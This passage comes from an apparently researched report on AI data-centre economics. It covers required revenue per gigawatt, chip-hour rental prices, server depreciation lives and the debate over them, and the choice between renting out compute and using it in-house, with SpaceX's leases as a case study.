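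| | Cost | Life | Share of cost needed each year | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | $30 billion | 5 years | 26.4% | $7.9 billion |
| Buildings, power and cooling | $15 billion | 20 years | 11.7% | $1.8 billion |
| Running costs | | | | $1.2 billion |
| **Total** | | | | **$10.9 billion** |

In the first year, $3 billion of the $7.9 billion for the equipment is the investors' return and $4.9 billion repays their investment. By the fifth year, only $7.2 billion of that investment remains to be repaid, so the return is $0.7 billion and the rest is repayment.

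The owner needs the $10.9 billion even if some of the capacity is unsold. If it sells 90%, it has to charge $12.1 billion per gigawatt sold.

The example's total of $10.9 billion would fall to about $9.8 billion with Bernstein's costs for Vera Rubin, rise to about $13.5 billion if Nvidia does sell $40 billion of equipment per gigawatt, or rise to $12.5 billion if the cost of capital were 15% instead of 10%. Epoch uses the same formula with a lower equipment cost and gets $8.5 billion per gigawatt of computer power, or about $13 billion if the equipment lasts only three years.

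The calculation generously assumes that the site opens and fills up on the day the owner pays for it, that the rent stays the same as the chips age, and that replacement chips cost as much as the first set. It also leaves out tax, so revenue has to be higher if investors want 10% after tax. But it is conservative in assuming that the chips have no resale value after five years.

### From a gigawatt to a chip-hour

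Van Nieuwerburgh counts about 1,170 racks of 72 GB300 chips on a 200-megawatt site. At that density, a gigawatt holds about 421,000 chips, which can provide 3.69 billion chip-hours a year. Dividing $12.1 billion by those chip-hours gives a required price of $3.28 per chip-hour when 90% of the hours sell. SemiAnalysis' figure of 48,000 chips per 100 megawatts would lower the required price to $2.87.

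Short-term rental prices are far higher. EconoTimes reported a late-November estimate of $10.85 an hour for the B300, the chip in the GB300 rack. At that price, a gigawatt rented out every hour would bring in $40 billion a year. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gives the same figure for what a gigawatt can earn, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the revenue from SpaceX's leases at $50 billion per gigawatt. At $40 billion a year, the owner in the example would recover the whole $45 billion in 14 months.

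Few owners can fill a whole site at such prices, and nobody can count on them for five years. Long contracts are a better guide to what most of the capacity will earn. On a take-or-pay contract for the entire site, the owner needs $10.9 million per megawatt, because the customer pays for all of it. Of the long contracts compared earlier, Nvidia's with IREN, at more than $18 million, and Nscale's, at $13.5 million, are well above that. With the example's costs, Microsoft's contract with IREN, at $9.7 million, would return only about 6% a year, less than the roughly 7% IREN pays on the debt behind it. IREN's own costs may well be lower than the example's, but the contract leaves little margin for error.

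If the megawatt figures in those contracts include only the power the computers use, revenue per megawatt of site power is about a sixth lower. Nscale's average would then be roughly $11.3 million, which barely covers the cost.

The required price also depends on the chip. A gigawatt holds only about 256,000 Vera Rubin chips, because each one draws more power. On Bernstein's costs, the owner must charge about $4.83 per chip-hour with 90% of capacity sold. Rubin may still be cheaper for a customer doing the same work, since a Rubin rack does 3.5 times as many calculations per second as a Blackwell rack by one common measure. Price per chip-hour is therefore a poor way to compare different chips, though it is fair for comparing sellers of the same chip.

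### Why a high margin can be a modest return

If the gigawatt in the example brings in $12 billion a year, running costs take $1.2 billion and depreciation takes $6.75 billion ($6 billion for the equipment and $0.75 billion for the buildings). That leaves $4.05 billion in operating profit, a margin of about 34%, which would be high in many industries.

But the owner spent $45 billion to get it, so the operating profit is a 9% return before tax. A software company with the same profit and margin but only $10 billion of assets would earn 40%.

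The 9% figure understates the data centre's return because the owner recovers part of the $45 billion each year. The internal rate of return, which accounts for this, is about 13%. That is above a 10% cost of capital, but by less than an investor might expect from a 34% margin.

At the required revenue of $10.9 billion, the operating margin is 27% and the owner earns the 10% return that its investors demand. At $9.5 billion, the margin is still 16%, but the return is below 6%. The site makes an operating profit at any revenue above about $8 billion, so between $8 billion and $10.9 billion it looks profitable but returns less than investors demand.

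Ordinary rental of bare machines appears to be only just above this level. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put its gross margin, which is profit before overheads such as sales and administration, at about 30%. With the example's costs, that means revenue of $11.4 billion and a return of 11% to 12% before overheads.

### Empty machines and lower prices

About 89% of the $10.9 billion goes to recovering the purchase price and covering the cost of capital. The owner bears these costs even when the chips are idle, so small changes in utilisation or the price charged have a large effect on the return.

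The table gives the yearly return before tax on a gigawatt of GB300 chips. It keeps running costs at $1.2 billion throughout, which slightly understates returns at the emptier sites. "Loss" means the owner never recovers what it spent.

| Price per chip-hour | 60% sold | 75% sold | 90% sold | 100% sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | Loss | Loss | 1% | 5% |
| $3.00 | Loss | 1% | 7% | 11% |
| $4.00 | 3% | 11% | 17% | 21% |
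| $5.00 | 11% | 19% | 26% | 31% |

With 90% of the site's capacity sold, a fall in price from $4 to $3 an hour cuts revenue by a quarter and the return by more than half, from 17% to 7%. Price rises have the opposite effect, which explains much of the excitement about the business in 2026. At $5 an hour, the owner earns its 10% return with only 59% of the chips rented, and at $10.85 it would need to rent just 27%.

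Higher utilisation can make up for a lower price, and vice versa. A full site at $3 earns as much as one that is three-quarters full at $4. An owner with a quarter of its chips idle at $4 would therefore earn more by cutting its price for everyone, as long as a cut of less than $1 filled the site.

If the owner could offer the lower price only to new customers, it could cut that price much further. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs about 24 cents per chip-hour, so any rent above that brings in more cash than leaving the chip idle. The owner would never have built the site to earn 50 cents per chip-hour, but it may accept that rent once the chips are in place.

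### What changes when a seller designs its own chips

GPUs are the largest item in the budget, and most of what a cloud company pays for them is Nvidia's gross profit. Bernstein assumes that Nvidia keeps about 70% of the price after production costs. Nvidia's gross profit would then be nearly $10 billion of the $14.1 billion spent on GPUs for a gigawatt of Vera Rubin capacity. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are trying to keep some of that money by using their own chips, Trainium, the TPU and Maia respectively.

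They can't keep all of it, because a company that designs its own chip has to pay its engineers and usually a partner as well. Google's partner is Broadcom, whose margin Bernstein puts at about 55%. If a chip cost as much to make as Nvidia's and carried a 55% margin instead of 70%, the GPUs in the table would cost $9.4 billion instead of $14.1 billion. That would lower the revenue needed by about $1.2 billion a year, or 11% of the total in the example. Engineering costs would reduce the saving, though they matter less to a company that makes many chips, as Amazon does.

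Bernstein's estimates for actual chips are less encouraging. In 2025 it expected racks with custom chips to save about 19% of the cost of a whole data centre. In its October 2026 model, a gigawatt of Google's TPU v7 costs $39.0 billion, only $0.5 billion less than Vera Rubin and $2.5 billion more than Nvidia's older GB200. A TPU system costs $2.7 million, compared with $7.5 million for a Rubin rack, but it also draws far less power, so a gigawatt takes 9,783 of them. A gigawatt of OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeno, would cost less, at $34.6 billion. Google and OpenAI publish less about their hardware than Nvidia does, so Bernstein relied more on industry reports and its own modelling for their chips.

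Whether an in-house chip is worthwhile depends on how much work it does for the money, which cost per gigawatt doesn't measure. If TPUs handled twice as many requests as Nvidia's chips for the same power, a gigawatt of them would be a bargain at $39 billion. Bernstein's cost per chip-hour is $1.29 for the TPU and $3.18 for Rubin, but that doesn't measure work either, and a single TPU may do much less.

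Companies' own claims are usually about work per dollar. Microsoft (2026) told analysts in July that its Maia 200 delivered 30% better performance per dollar than the latest hardware in its data centres. It did not say which chips it had compared, on which tasks, or whether the figure included the cost of designing Maia. If the claim holds for all the equipment, $23 billion of it would do the work of the $30 billion in the example. The revenue needed for that work would fall by 17%, to about $9 billion a year.

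Microsoft also claimed that its Maia chip delivers 40% better performance per watt when it runs Microsoft's own models, which the company designs together with the chip. Such a gain would matter most where electricity is scarce, because the same building and power connection could serve more customers. But a customer that rents Maia to run other models may benefit less, and would then want a lower price.

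In-house chips, like faster chips in general, help a seller most when it charges for answers instead of renting out machines. A lab that rents whole machines from the seller will compare their speed with that of other machines and may ask for a discount.

### Dearer memory and other parts in 2026

Memory was the main reason that equipment costs rose in 2026. AI chips need fast high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the other processors in the rack need large amounts of ordinary memory. In June, Rasgon and colleagues at Bernstein estimated that a Vera Rubin rack would cost $9.1 million, according to 卜淑情 (2026), in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. Memory and storage accounted for $3.2 million of this, and would have cost about $2 million at earlier prices. Bernstein expected the price of the newest HBM to more than triple by 2027. It estimated that a gigawatt of Vera Rubin capacity would cost about $47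 billion, compared with $40.5 billion for the Blackwell generation.

Mujtaba reported in *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* that the chairman of Foxconn, which assembles servers, also gave a figure of $47 billion. This was probably not a separate estimate, because the chairman's figures for the number of racks, the price of each and the electricity bill were all the same as Bernstein's.

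By October, Bernstein had reduced its rack price to $7.5 million and its total to the $39.5 billion in the first table. Cheaper parts explain only some of the 17% reduction. Bernstein lowered its forecast for HBM from $48 to about $31 per gigabyte, but it also assumed much less storage in each rack and stopped counting external storage. It raised its price for ordinary memory by 11%. It warned that memory prices were changing so fast that it might soon need to revise the model again.

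Memory and storage costs changed by about $5 billion per gigawatt between the two estimates. Spread over five years at 10%, that is $1.3 billion a year, as much as Bernstein's estimate of the entire electricity bill.

Buildings are becoming more expensive too. GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines for power plants, has been raising its prices while customers wait for delivery, according to The Information. The owner can spread these increases over 20 years, so an extra $1 billion of building costs adds $117 million to the revenue needed each year, compared with $264 million for an extra $1 billion of chips.

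Sellers have passed on at least part of the increase. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said in July that higher component prices were affecting the whole industry and were reflected in the company's newer contracts. Between May and November, rents for Nvidia's B200 rose 28% on the spot market, 22% on one-year contracts and 14% on two-year contracts, according to 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. The chip shortage probably contributed more to these increases than the cost of making chips did, and the increases could disappear when the shortage ends.

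A seller that agreed a price before it bought the chips has no such protection, unless the contract lets it charge more when its costs rise. If it priced a full site to earn 10% and the equipment then cost $35 billion instead of $30 billion, its return would fall to about 6%.

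## Estimating how long the chips will earn

The estimate that a gigawatt has to bring in $10.9 billion a year assumes that its chips earn for five years. Sellers bought most of their chips too recently to know whether that is right. The best evidence comes from two older Nvidia models, the A100 (2020) and the H100 (2022), which sellers bought in smaller numbers than they are buying chips now.

### Working life, earning life and accounting life

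A chip's working life ends when it breaks and isn't worth repairing, which seems to take a long time. MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* quotes an executive at one of the earliest neoclouds, who said the company still runs GPUs it has already fully depreciated.

A chip's earning life ends when customers will no longer pay more than it costs to run. Running the example site costs about 33 cents per chip-hour, and an H100 uses less power than the chips in that example. Neocloud customers were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100 in mid-October, so the rent could fall by more than 80% before the owner would do better to switch the chip off.

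The earning life can end sooner at a site that is short of electricity, because the old chip takes up power that a new one could use. New equipment in the example costs $7.9 billion a year per gigawatt. If it brought in $20 billion, roughly the rate on IREN's three-year contracts, old chips using the same power would have to bring in more than $12.1 billion to be worth keeping. If it brought in only $10.9 billion, the old chips would have to bring in more than $3 billion. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) went further, arguing that once Blackwell chips were plentiful, running H100s at such sites would make no sense at any rental price. That is too strong, because a high enough rent would justify keeping them.

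The accounting life is the useful life a company uses to calculate depreciation. It is a forecast, and when a company changes it, the company spreads the remaining cost over the remaining years and leaves past profits unchanged. Suppose an owner depreciates $30 billion of equipment over six years, at $5 billion a year, and decides after two years that the equipment will last only four years in total. The owner then depreciates the remaining $20 billion over the next two years, so the yearly charge doubles to $10 billion.

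### The lives in the companies' accounts

*GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) collects the current server lives of five large buyers from their annual reports. The table also includes Oracle and Nebius, using older accounts, and the changes the companies have made to these lives since 2020.

| Company | Server life | Changes since 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Six years, or five for some equipment | 2020: three to four years. 2022: four to five. 2024: five to six. 2025: some equipment back to five |
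| Microsoft | Two to six years | July 2020: three to four years. July 2022: four to six |
| Alphabet | Generally six years | 2021: three to four years. 2023: four to six |
| Meta | Five to 5.5 years | 2022: four to five years. 2025: most equipment to 5.5 |
| Oracle | Six years (fiscal 2025) | June 2022: four to five years. June 2024: five to six |
| CoreWeave | Six years | 2023: five to six years |
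| Nebius | Four years (2024) | n/a |

Amazon attributed its 2022 extension to improvements in its hardware, software and data-centre designs. Microsoft gave a similar reason that year, saying better software let it run its servers more efficiently. Other companies mostly said only that they had reviewed their estimates.

Amazon's longer useful-life estimates cut its depreciation by $3.6 billion in 2022 and $3.2 billion in 2024, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. Amazon partly reversed these extensions on 1 January 2025, adding back $1.4 billion that year. Amazon (2026) attributed the reversal to faster technological change, particularly in AI. Meta lengthened the estimated life of most of its servers on the same day, lowering its depreciation for the year by $2.9 billion.

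None of the five filings that Sean examined has a separate line for GPUs. Microsoft's range of two to six years could mean that its AI chips have a shorter life than its ordinary servers, or the same life. Amazon does not say how much of the equipment it returned to a five-year life was for AI.

### The charge that profits are overstated

Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, began a public campaign against these estimates in November 2025. Burry argued that Nvidia releases new chips every two or three years, so buying more of them is no reason to lengthen their estimated lives. The Wealth Advisor's *‘Big Short’ Investor Michael Burry Accuses AI Hyperscalers Of Artificially Boosting Earnings* quotes Burry calling the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era".

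Michael Burry estimated that the large cloud companies would understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. By 2028, this would inflate Oracle's profit by 26.9% and Meta's by 20.8%, according to The Deep Dive's *Michael Burry Flags Big Tech’s Depreciation Tweaks Could Overstate Earnings*. IBTimes UK's *Michael Burry Reveals 'Sinister' Accounting Tricks of Mag 7 Firms* reported that he later raised the Oracle estimate to as much as 62%. Such estimates depend heavily on how long the critic assumes the servers will last.

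Jim Chanos, who bet against the energy company Enron before it collapsed, raised similar concerns, according to Parameter. Burry had disclosed options worth $187 million that would gain value if Nvidia's shares fell, which is a reason to check the figures.

Depreciating chips over too many years only postpones the cost, as with the $100 machine whose customers left early. An owner that depreciates $30 billion of equipment over six years reports $5 billion a year more profit than one that depreciates it over three, but has $15 billion left to write off if the chips stop earning after three years.

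Shorter server lives could substantially reduce a hyperscaler's profit without wiping it out. Depreciation was 19% of AWS's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, up from 11% two years earlier. Suppose all of it had been for servers with six-year lives, and AWS had used four years from the start. Its depreciation would have been at most 50% higher, and an increase of that size would have lowered its operating margin for the quarter from 38% to about 28%. A seller with thinner margins or heavy interest payments has much less room to overestimate how long its servers will last.

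Burry's argument is weaker where it assumes that a chip's useful life ends when the next one is released. A faster chip lowers what customers will pay for an older one, but they may still pay well above its running cost. *On GPU Depreciation*, a paper from Ornn, which publishes prices for rented computing, cites a warning in The Economist that cutting server lives to one or two years could take $2 trillion to $4 trillion off the value of big technology companies. Nvidia's recent chips have already earned revenue for more than two years.

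### Why two companies can use different lives

Cooper, who writes about company accounts for investors, answered Burry in September 2026. In *Hyperscaler depreciation*, Cooper (2026) argued that Amazon and Meta could both be right, because a useful life is meant to be how long a particular company expects to use an asset. Meta uses its chips for its own products, including the systems that choose advertisements, and might keep using an old chip after AWS's customers had switched to newer ones.

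A company that plans to sell its servers after three years should also account for their resale value, depreciating only the part of the cost that it doesn't expect to recover. If it bought a server for $100 and expected to sell it for $40, it would charge $20 a year. A company that kept the same server for six years, until it was worthless, would charge a similar amount, about $17 a year, even though the server's useful life was twice as long.

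Cooper also thinks companies have a reason to estimate realistically, because a mistake eventually forces them to explain higher depreciation or a loss. Amazon, for example, recorded about $920 million of extra depreciation and related charges when it decided to retire some equipment early. But investors may learn of a mistake only after years of inflated profits, and some companies leave losses on discarded equipment out of the adjusted profits they promote.

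The rules for writing down equipment are also slow to expose a mistake. The accounting scholar Rajgopal explains in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (2026) that American companies first compare an asset's book value with all the cash they expect from it, without discounting that cash for the time it takes to arrive. Suppose equipment has $15 billion left on the books and its owner expects $5.5 billion a year from it for three more years. The total is $16.5 billion, so the owner doesn't write the equipment down, even though those payments are worth only $13.7 billion today at a 10% cost of capital. Companies usually apply the test to groups of assets, so profitable equipment can also hide a loss on the rest.

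### What older chips earn

Sellers say they expect old chips to keep earning mainly because the chips can move to less demanding work, many are still under contract, and new chips are scarce.

The evidence on less demanding work is fairly good. Many tasks, such as processing documents overnight, don't need a quick answer, so a cheap old chip can do them. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* compared the cost of generating text at rental prices from 1 September 2026. On gpt-oss-120b, a model that uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each token, the cost per million tokens at full use was $0.12 on an A100, $0.27 on an H100 and $0.15 on the much newer B200. On an older model that uses all its parameters for each token, the A100 cost an estimated $0.28 and the B200 $0.16. The A100 and H100 results for gpt-oss-120b came from different software setups, so that comparison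 is less certain.

These figures explain why a customer would choose an A100, but part of the reason is that its rent is already low. They don't show that the rent gives the owner a good return on the purchase price.

Customers rented more A100s in 2026. Among the on-demand sellers that Ornn tracks, the share of listed A100s that were rented rose from 74% in March to 90% in September. Over the same months, the number listed rose by 13% and the spot rent rose by 20%. Sellers were therefore finding customers for a six-year-old chip design without cutting the price, although some of the individual chips were newer.

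Contracts have also helped, including the three-year renewals that CoreWeave got for some A100s. But an owner that depreciates its equipment over six years has to find a new customer for the last year or two once a four- or five-year contract ends. If the equipment cost $30 billion and nobody wants it after a five-year contract, the owner still has $5 billion to write off.

Scarcity may explain more of the recent strength than either of these. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that H100 rents rose 22% in a month to $3.28 an hour in early September, apparently because customers could not get enough newer chips. An H100 then cost about 70% as much to rent as an H200 and half as much as a B200. EconoTimes reported a lower rent of $2.74 for mid-October, though the two figures may cover different sellers.

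Resale prices were also high. Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines* reported in July 2026 that the H100 had kept nearly 80% of its original value and that the A100 had kept most of its value. On a six-year schedule, a four-year-old chip has a third of its cost left on the books. Owners who sold H100s at those prices would have made an accounting profit, whereas Burry's argument implies a loss.

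But few used AI chips change hands, and a few sales during a shortage are weak evidence of what thousands of owners could get in a slump. Princeton CITP noted in December 2025 that a buyer needs a data centre with enough power, cooling and expertise, so the likely buyers are mostly the same companies as the likely sellers. In a glut, they would all be trying to sell. It concluded that resale prices would not support useful lives of five or six years. Prices in 2026 have not borne out that forecast, but there has been no such glut.

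Ornn also estimates what chips would rent for under contracts of different lengths. The table gives those prices as a share of the one-month price. The last column gives the rent for the fourth and fifth years, calculated from the difference between the three-year and five-year prices.

| Chip | One-year contract | Three-year contract | Five-year contract | Implied rent in years four and five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
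| A100 | 93% | 84% | 80% | 74% |
| H100 | 86% | 68% | 60% | 47% |
| H200 | 80% | 51% | 44% | 33% |
| B200 | 98% | 69% | 54% | 31% |
| B300 | 81% | 61% | 54% | 43% |

The A100's rent falls little because it has already lost much of its premium over other chips. Ornn expects the rents of newer chips to fall by more than half by years four and five, so the A100's recent stability is a poor guide to their future rents. A B300 that kept 43% of its late-November rent of $10.85 would rent for about $4.70, well above the $3.28 that the example needs. But nobody has to trade at Ornn's estimates, and a B300 owner who earns today's high short-term rent can't count on either figure.

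Across the industry, the margin is thinner than these examples suggest. According to Blockworks, the analyst Azeem Azhar estimated that AI computing outside China brought in $25 billion in the first quarter of 2026, against $21 billion of depreciation. The remaining $4 billion had to cover electricity, staff and the cost of capital. If all that depreciation were for chips written off over five years, writing them off over four would raise it to about $26 billion, more than the revenue.

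On this evidence, Burry's estimate of two or three years was too short for the A100 and H100. A useful life of five years looks reasonable for them, and six is possible. These figures are much less certain for Blackwell and Rubin chips, because sellers are buying more of them and will have to find uses for them all at once when they age.

### The example with a four-year equipment life

If the equipment's life is four years instead of five, a gigawatt needs about $1.6 billion more revenue a year, for a total of $12.4 billion. The owner has to recover the same $30 billion in less time, so the equipment must bring in 31.5% of that cost each year, up from 26.4%. Everything else in the earlier calculation stays the same, including the 10% cost of capital.

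The last two columns assume that the site brings in $12 billion a year for as long as the equipment earns, and that the accounts use the correct useful life for it.

| Equipment life | Revenue needed each year | Price per chip-hour with 90% sold | Operating margin on $12 billion | Yearly return on $12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $15.0 billion | $4.53 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 years | $12.4 billion | $3.74 | 21% | 9% |
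| 5 years | $10.9 billion | $3.28 | 34% | 13% |
| 6 years | $9.9 billion | $2.97 | 42% | 16% |

The danger for an investor is that the chips may stop earning sooner than the accounts assume. If the owner assumes a six-year life but the equipment earns for only four, the site reports a 42% margin until the chips stop earning, while its actual return is 9%, which is below the cost of capital.

Nscale's average contract, at $13.5 million per megawatt, would still cover the cost if the chips had a four-year life, but not a three-year one. Ordinary rental of bare machines would fare worse. At the $11.4 billion a year that matches its typical gross margin, the return before overheads would fall from 11–12% to just under 7%.

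An owner that could sell its equipment after four years for $7.2 billion, 24% of what it paid, would need the same yearly revenue as one that used the equipment for five years and then got nothing for it. H100 owners could apparently have got a far larger share of their purchase price in 2026. But an owner deciding now whether to build has to guess what buyers will pay in 2030.

### Microsoft's longer life for buildings

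In July 2026, Microsoft lengthened the useful life of its data centres and offices from 15 to 25 years, citing its experience of operating them and how long it expected to use them. It did not change the useful life of its servers. Hood expected the change to add very little to operating profit in the year to June 2027.

The revenue a site needs depends less on how long its buildings last than on how long its chips last. In the example, extending the life of the $15 billion of buildings, power and cooling from 15 to 25 years would save about $0.3 billion a year, a fifth of what one extra year of equipment life would save. Even that saving requires the power and cooling systems to last as long as the buildings. Cooper points out that American rules, unlike international ones, don't require companies to depreciate the major parts of an asset separately, which can make the depreciation charge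 too low in the early years.

The change had a much larger effect on Microsoft's reported capex because of how accountants treat leases. If a lease covers most of a building's remaining life, Microsoft counts it as a finance lease, which is in effect a purchase, and includes it in capex. It leaves out ordinary rentals, known as operating leases. American companies commonly take "most" to mean 75% or more, which is about 11 years for a new building with a 15-year life and about 19 years for one with a 25-year life. A new 15-year lease would therefore usually drop out of capex, even though Microsoft would occupy the same building and owe the same rent.

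Microsoft's capex forecast for calendar 2026 fell from $190 billion to about $175 billion as a result. Hood said that actual spending had not changed (Fortune, 2026) and told analysts that investment plans were otherwise the same. Adding back the $15 billion makes the new forecast comparable with the old one. The adjustment could grow in later years, since Microsoft had signed $329.1 billion of data-centre leases that had not yet begun, according to BTW Media.

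More operating leases would make Microsoft's capex look lower but may make its free cash flow look worse as the rent comes due. Microsoft pays the rent on an operating lease out of the cash from running its business, which reduces free cash flow, whereas most of the payment on a finance lease counts as repaying debt and doesn't reduce it.

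## Deciding how much capacity to keep and how much to sell

A company that owns AI chips can rent them out or use them for its own products and research, which is called first-party use. SpaceX, Meta and Microsoft do both. Each chip they keep costs them the rent an outsider would have paid.

### The keep-or-sell rule

The owner should keep capacity for its own use only while that use is worth more than the price an outsider would pay. The cost of the chips is irrelevant to this choice because the owner has already spent the money. It matters only when the owner decides whether to buy more.

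The rule applies to each block of capacity separately. Suppose a company has one gigawatt and three uses for it. The table compares a made-up value for each use with two outside prices. The lower price, $13.5 million per megawatt per year, is the average of Nscale's long contracts. The higher, $50 million, is roughly what Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate SpaceX charges.

| First-party use | Capacity | Yearly value per megawatt | If outsiders pay $13.5 million | If outsiders pay $50 million |
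|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing advertisements | 300 MW | $60 million | Keep | Keep |
| Training new models | 400 MW | $20 million | Keep | Sell |
| Running a free chatbot | 300 MW | $8 million | Sell | Sell |

At the lower price, the company should rent out the 300 megawatts its chatbot uses, because that capacity is worth $2.4 billion to the company but would rent for about $4.1 billion a year. At the higher price, it should also stop training models and rent out 700 megawatts for $35 billion, even though its models are as promising as before.

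The owner first has to subtract the cost of finding and serving the customer from the outside price. If the customer is a rival, as Anthropic is to SpaceX's Grok, the owner may also lose business to it. But if Anthropic could have found the chips elsewhere, refusing would have lost SpaceX the rent without protecting Grok. A long lease calls for a further deduction, because the owner can't take the chips back if its own needs grow.

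The value of using capacity in-house is much harder to estimate than the rent it could earn. Advertising is easier than most uses because a company can let a larger model choose the advertisements for some of its users, compare sales with those from everyone else, and have an answer within weeks. Training a new model may take months, and the model may not earn anything for years, if at all.

Suppose the company in the table wants 300 megawatts for six months to train a model. At $13.5 million per megawatt a year, it gives up about $2 billion in rent. If the model pays off in three years and the company's capital costs 10% a year, the payoff has to average $2.7 billion to match that rent. If the model has a one-in-four chance of success, a successful model has to be worth almost $11 billion. At SpaceX's prices, it would have to be worth about $40 billion. Nobody can forecast the value of an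 unfinished model well enough to say whether it will exceed such a threshold.

Accounting also makes renting look better, because rent counts as revenue in the quarter when the customer uses the chips, while a training run appears only as a cost. Inside the company, the bias may instead be toward research, because the researchers who want the chips are often best placed to forecast what they will achieve with them. Charging each team the market rent makes the cost visible, but someone still has to decide how large the research budget should be.

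### SpaceX rents out what it built for Grok

SpaceX got its data centres by acquiring xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had built them to train and run Grok. It began renting them out on a large scale in May 2026. SpaceX said in its share prospectus that it could use its computers for its own AI, including Grok 5, which was then being trained at the Colossus II site, while renting "select compute capacity" to others (quoted in Willison, 2026). It also described the first lease, to Anthropic, as a chance to "monetize unused compute capacity", according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

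Anthropic got all of the original Colossus site in Memphis, with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, and some newer chips at Colossus II. SpaceX moved its own training to Colossus II. That division fits the rule, since many of the chips at the first site were H100s and H200s, which are less useful than newer chips for training a frontier model but can still be rented out.

Most of the terms in the next table come from company filings. Fortune (2026) gives the number of chips in the original Anthropic deal, and *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares that deal's exit terms with the newer ones in Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October. The Google terms come from Particle.news' *SpaceX Signs $920 Million‑a‑Month Compute Deal With Google*. Information on the lease to Reflection, a startup that makes open models, comes from a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Techyes' *SpaceX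 is leasing AI compute to Reflection, too* (2026).

| Lease | Monthly payment | GPUs | Runs to | Earliest exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, terms of May 2026 | $1.25 billion | About 325,000 | May 2029 | Early November 2026 |
| Anthropic, terms filed in October 2026 | About $3.1 billion from December | n/a | 2029 | Early April 2027 for one agreement, end of May for the other |
| Google | $920 million from October 2026 | About 110,000 | June 2029 | About the end of March 2027 |
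| Reflection | $150 million | n/a | 2029 | n/a |

The widely reported figure for Anthropic's payments, $1.25 billion a month or $15 billion a year, is out of date. The newer terms come to about $37 billion a year, and Google's lease adds another $11 billion.

On the original terms, Anthropic was paying about $5.30 per chip-hour and Google about $11.50. The age of Anthropic's chips probably explains part of the difference, and Google's price also covers other processors and memory. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues calculated that the two deals brought in three and four times as much per megawatt as other sellers were charging. They had never seen a rental that was both so large and so short.

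Google wanted the chips as "bridge capacity" for Gemini Enterprise, its AI service for businesses, according to The Next Web. It agreed to pay that price despite having its own TPUs and data centres, so it presumably expected the chips to be worth more than $11 billion a year to it. If SpaceX had not delivered by 30 September, Google could have left after a one-month grace period or accepted fewer GPUs for a lower fee.

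SpaceX would find it hard to show that using its chips itself was worth as much as leasing them out. At Google's price, keeping 100,000 chips for Grok means giving up about $10 billion a year. In the second quarter of 2026, SpaceX's AI segment, including advertising on X, brought in about $1 billion excluding the new leases. Only the value of future models could justify keeping many chips at that price.

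Asked in August how much capacity SpaceX would withhold from customers, Musk guessed that training Grok would take "maybe 10%", according to the transcript published by SpaceX (2026). SpaceX would not rent out all of the other 90%, because it also needs chips to run Grok for users. The 10% could still be a lot of computing. SpaceX had 1.4 gigawatts in June, planned to have more than 2 by the end of 2026, and was aiming for closer to 10 than 5 by the end of 2027. If it reached 8 gigawatts, a tenth would be 0.8 gigawatts, twice its total capacity in mid-2025.

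#### What the short leases are worth

Musk described the first Anthropic deal as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice on either side, and wrote, "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's." These terms let SpaceX take the chips back fairly quickly if it needs them for Grok, or raise the price if rents go up, but they also let Anthropic leave just as quickly if rents fall.

*SpaceX最大单一客户曝光* (杨, 2026) reports from Anthropic's prospectus that Anthropic could pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion by 2029. But if Anthropic gave notice as early as possible, it would pay at most about $19 billion from December onwards. SpaceX's own figures show a similar gap. The cloud agreements it signed in the second quarter represented $14.1 billion of contracted sales, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), although the Anthropic and Google deals alone could have brought in about $75 billion if they had run to 2029.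 The $14.1 billion is close to what the two customers would have owed if both had left as early as possible.

SpaceX depends heavily on keeping Anthropic as a customer. One customer, called "Customer B" in SpaceX's filing, provided 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that this customer was Anthropic. Its payments would have been about $5 billion, or two-thirds of the AI segment's revenue.

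In August, SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, told analysts that new spending on computing was paying for itself in less than a year. That is plausible at SpaceX's prices. A gigawatt that cost $45 billion, as in the earlier example, and brought in $50 billion a year would recover its cost in about 11 months. But SpaceX's newest contract at the time, worth $6.7 billion, lasted only six months. After six months at that rate, the example site would still have more than $20 billion to recover. If it then earned only Nscale's average of $13.5 million per megawatt, recovering the rest would take another 20 months. The site would still recover its cost in just over two years, while its chips may earn for five. Even a brief period of very high rents therefore greatly reduces the owner's risk, and a site that opens after those rents have fallen is riskier.

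SpaceX is building many more sites. In August, Johnsen expected capital spending in each of the next two quarters to be similar to the second quarter's $18.4 billion, of which about $15.8 billion was for AI computing. *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026) reports that by October he expected $35 billion to $40 billion for the fourth quarter. The first leases used chips that SpaceX already had, but the rent on new chips has to cover their full cost, because SpaceX could choose not to buy them.

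Adjusted EBITDA, one of SpaceX's favoured measures of profit, excludes depreciation. Renting out an idle chip therefore raises it by nearly the whole rent, but it is a poor guide to whether buying another chip is worthwhile. In the second quarter, the AI segment made $1.15 billion of adjusted EBITDA but an operating loss of $1.26 billion. The segment made its first operating profit in the third quarter, when it had a full three months of rent from Anthropic.

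### Meta's plans and what it has confirmed

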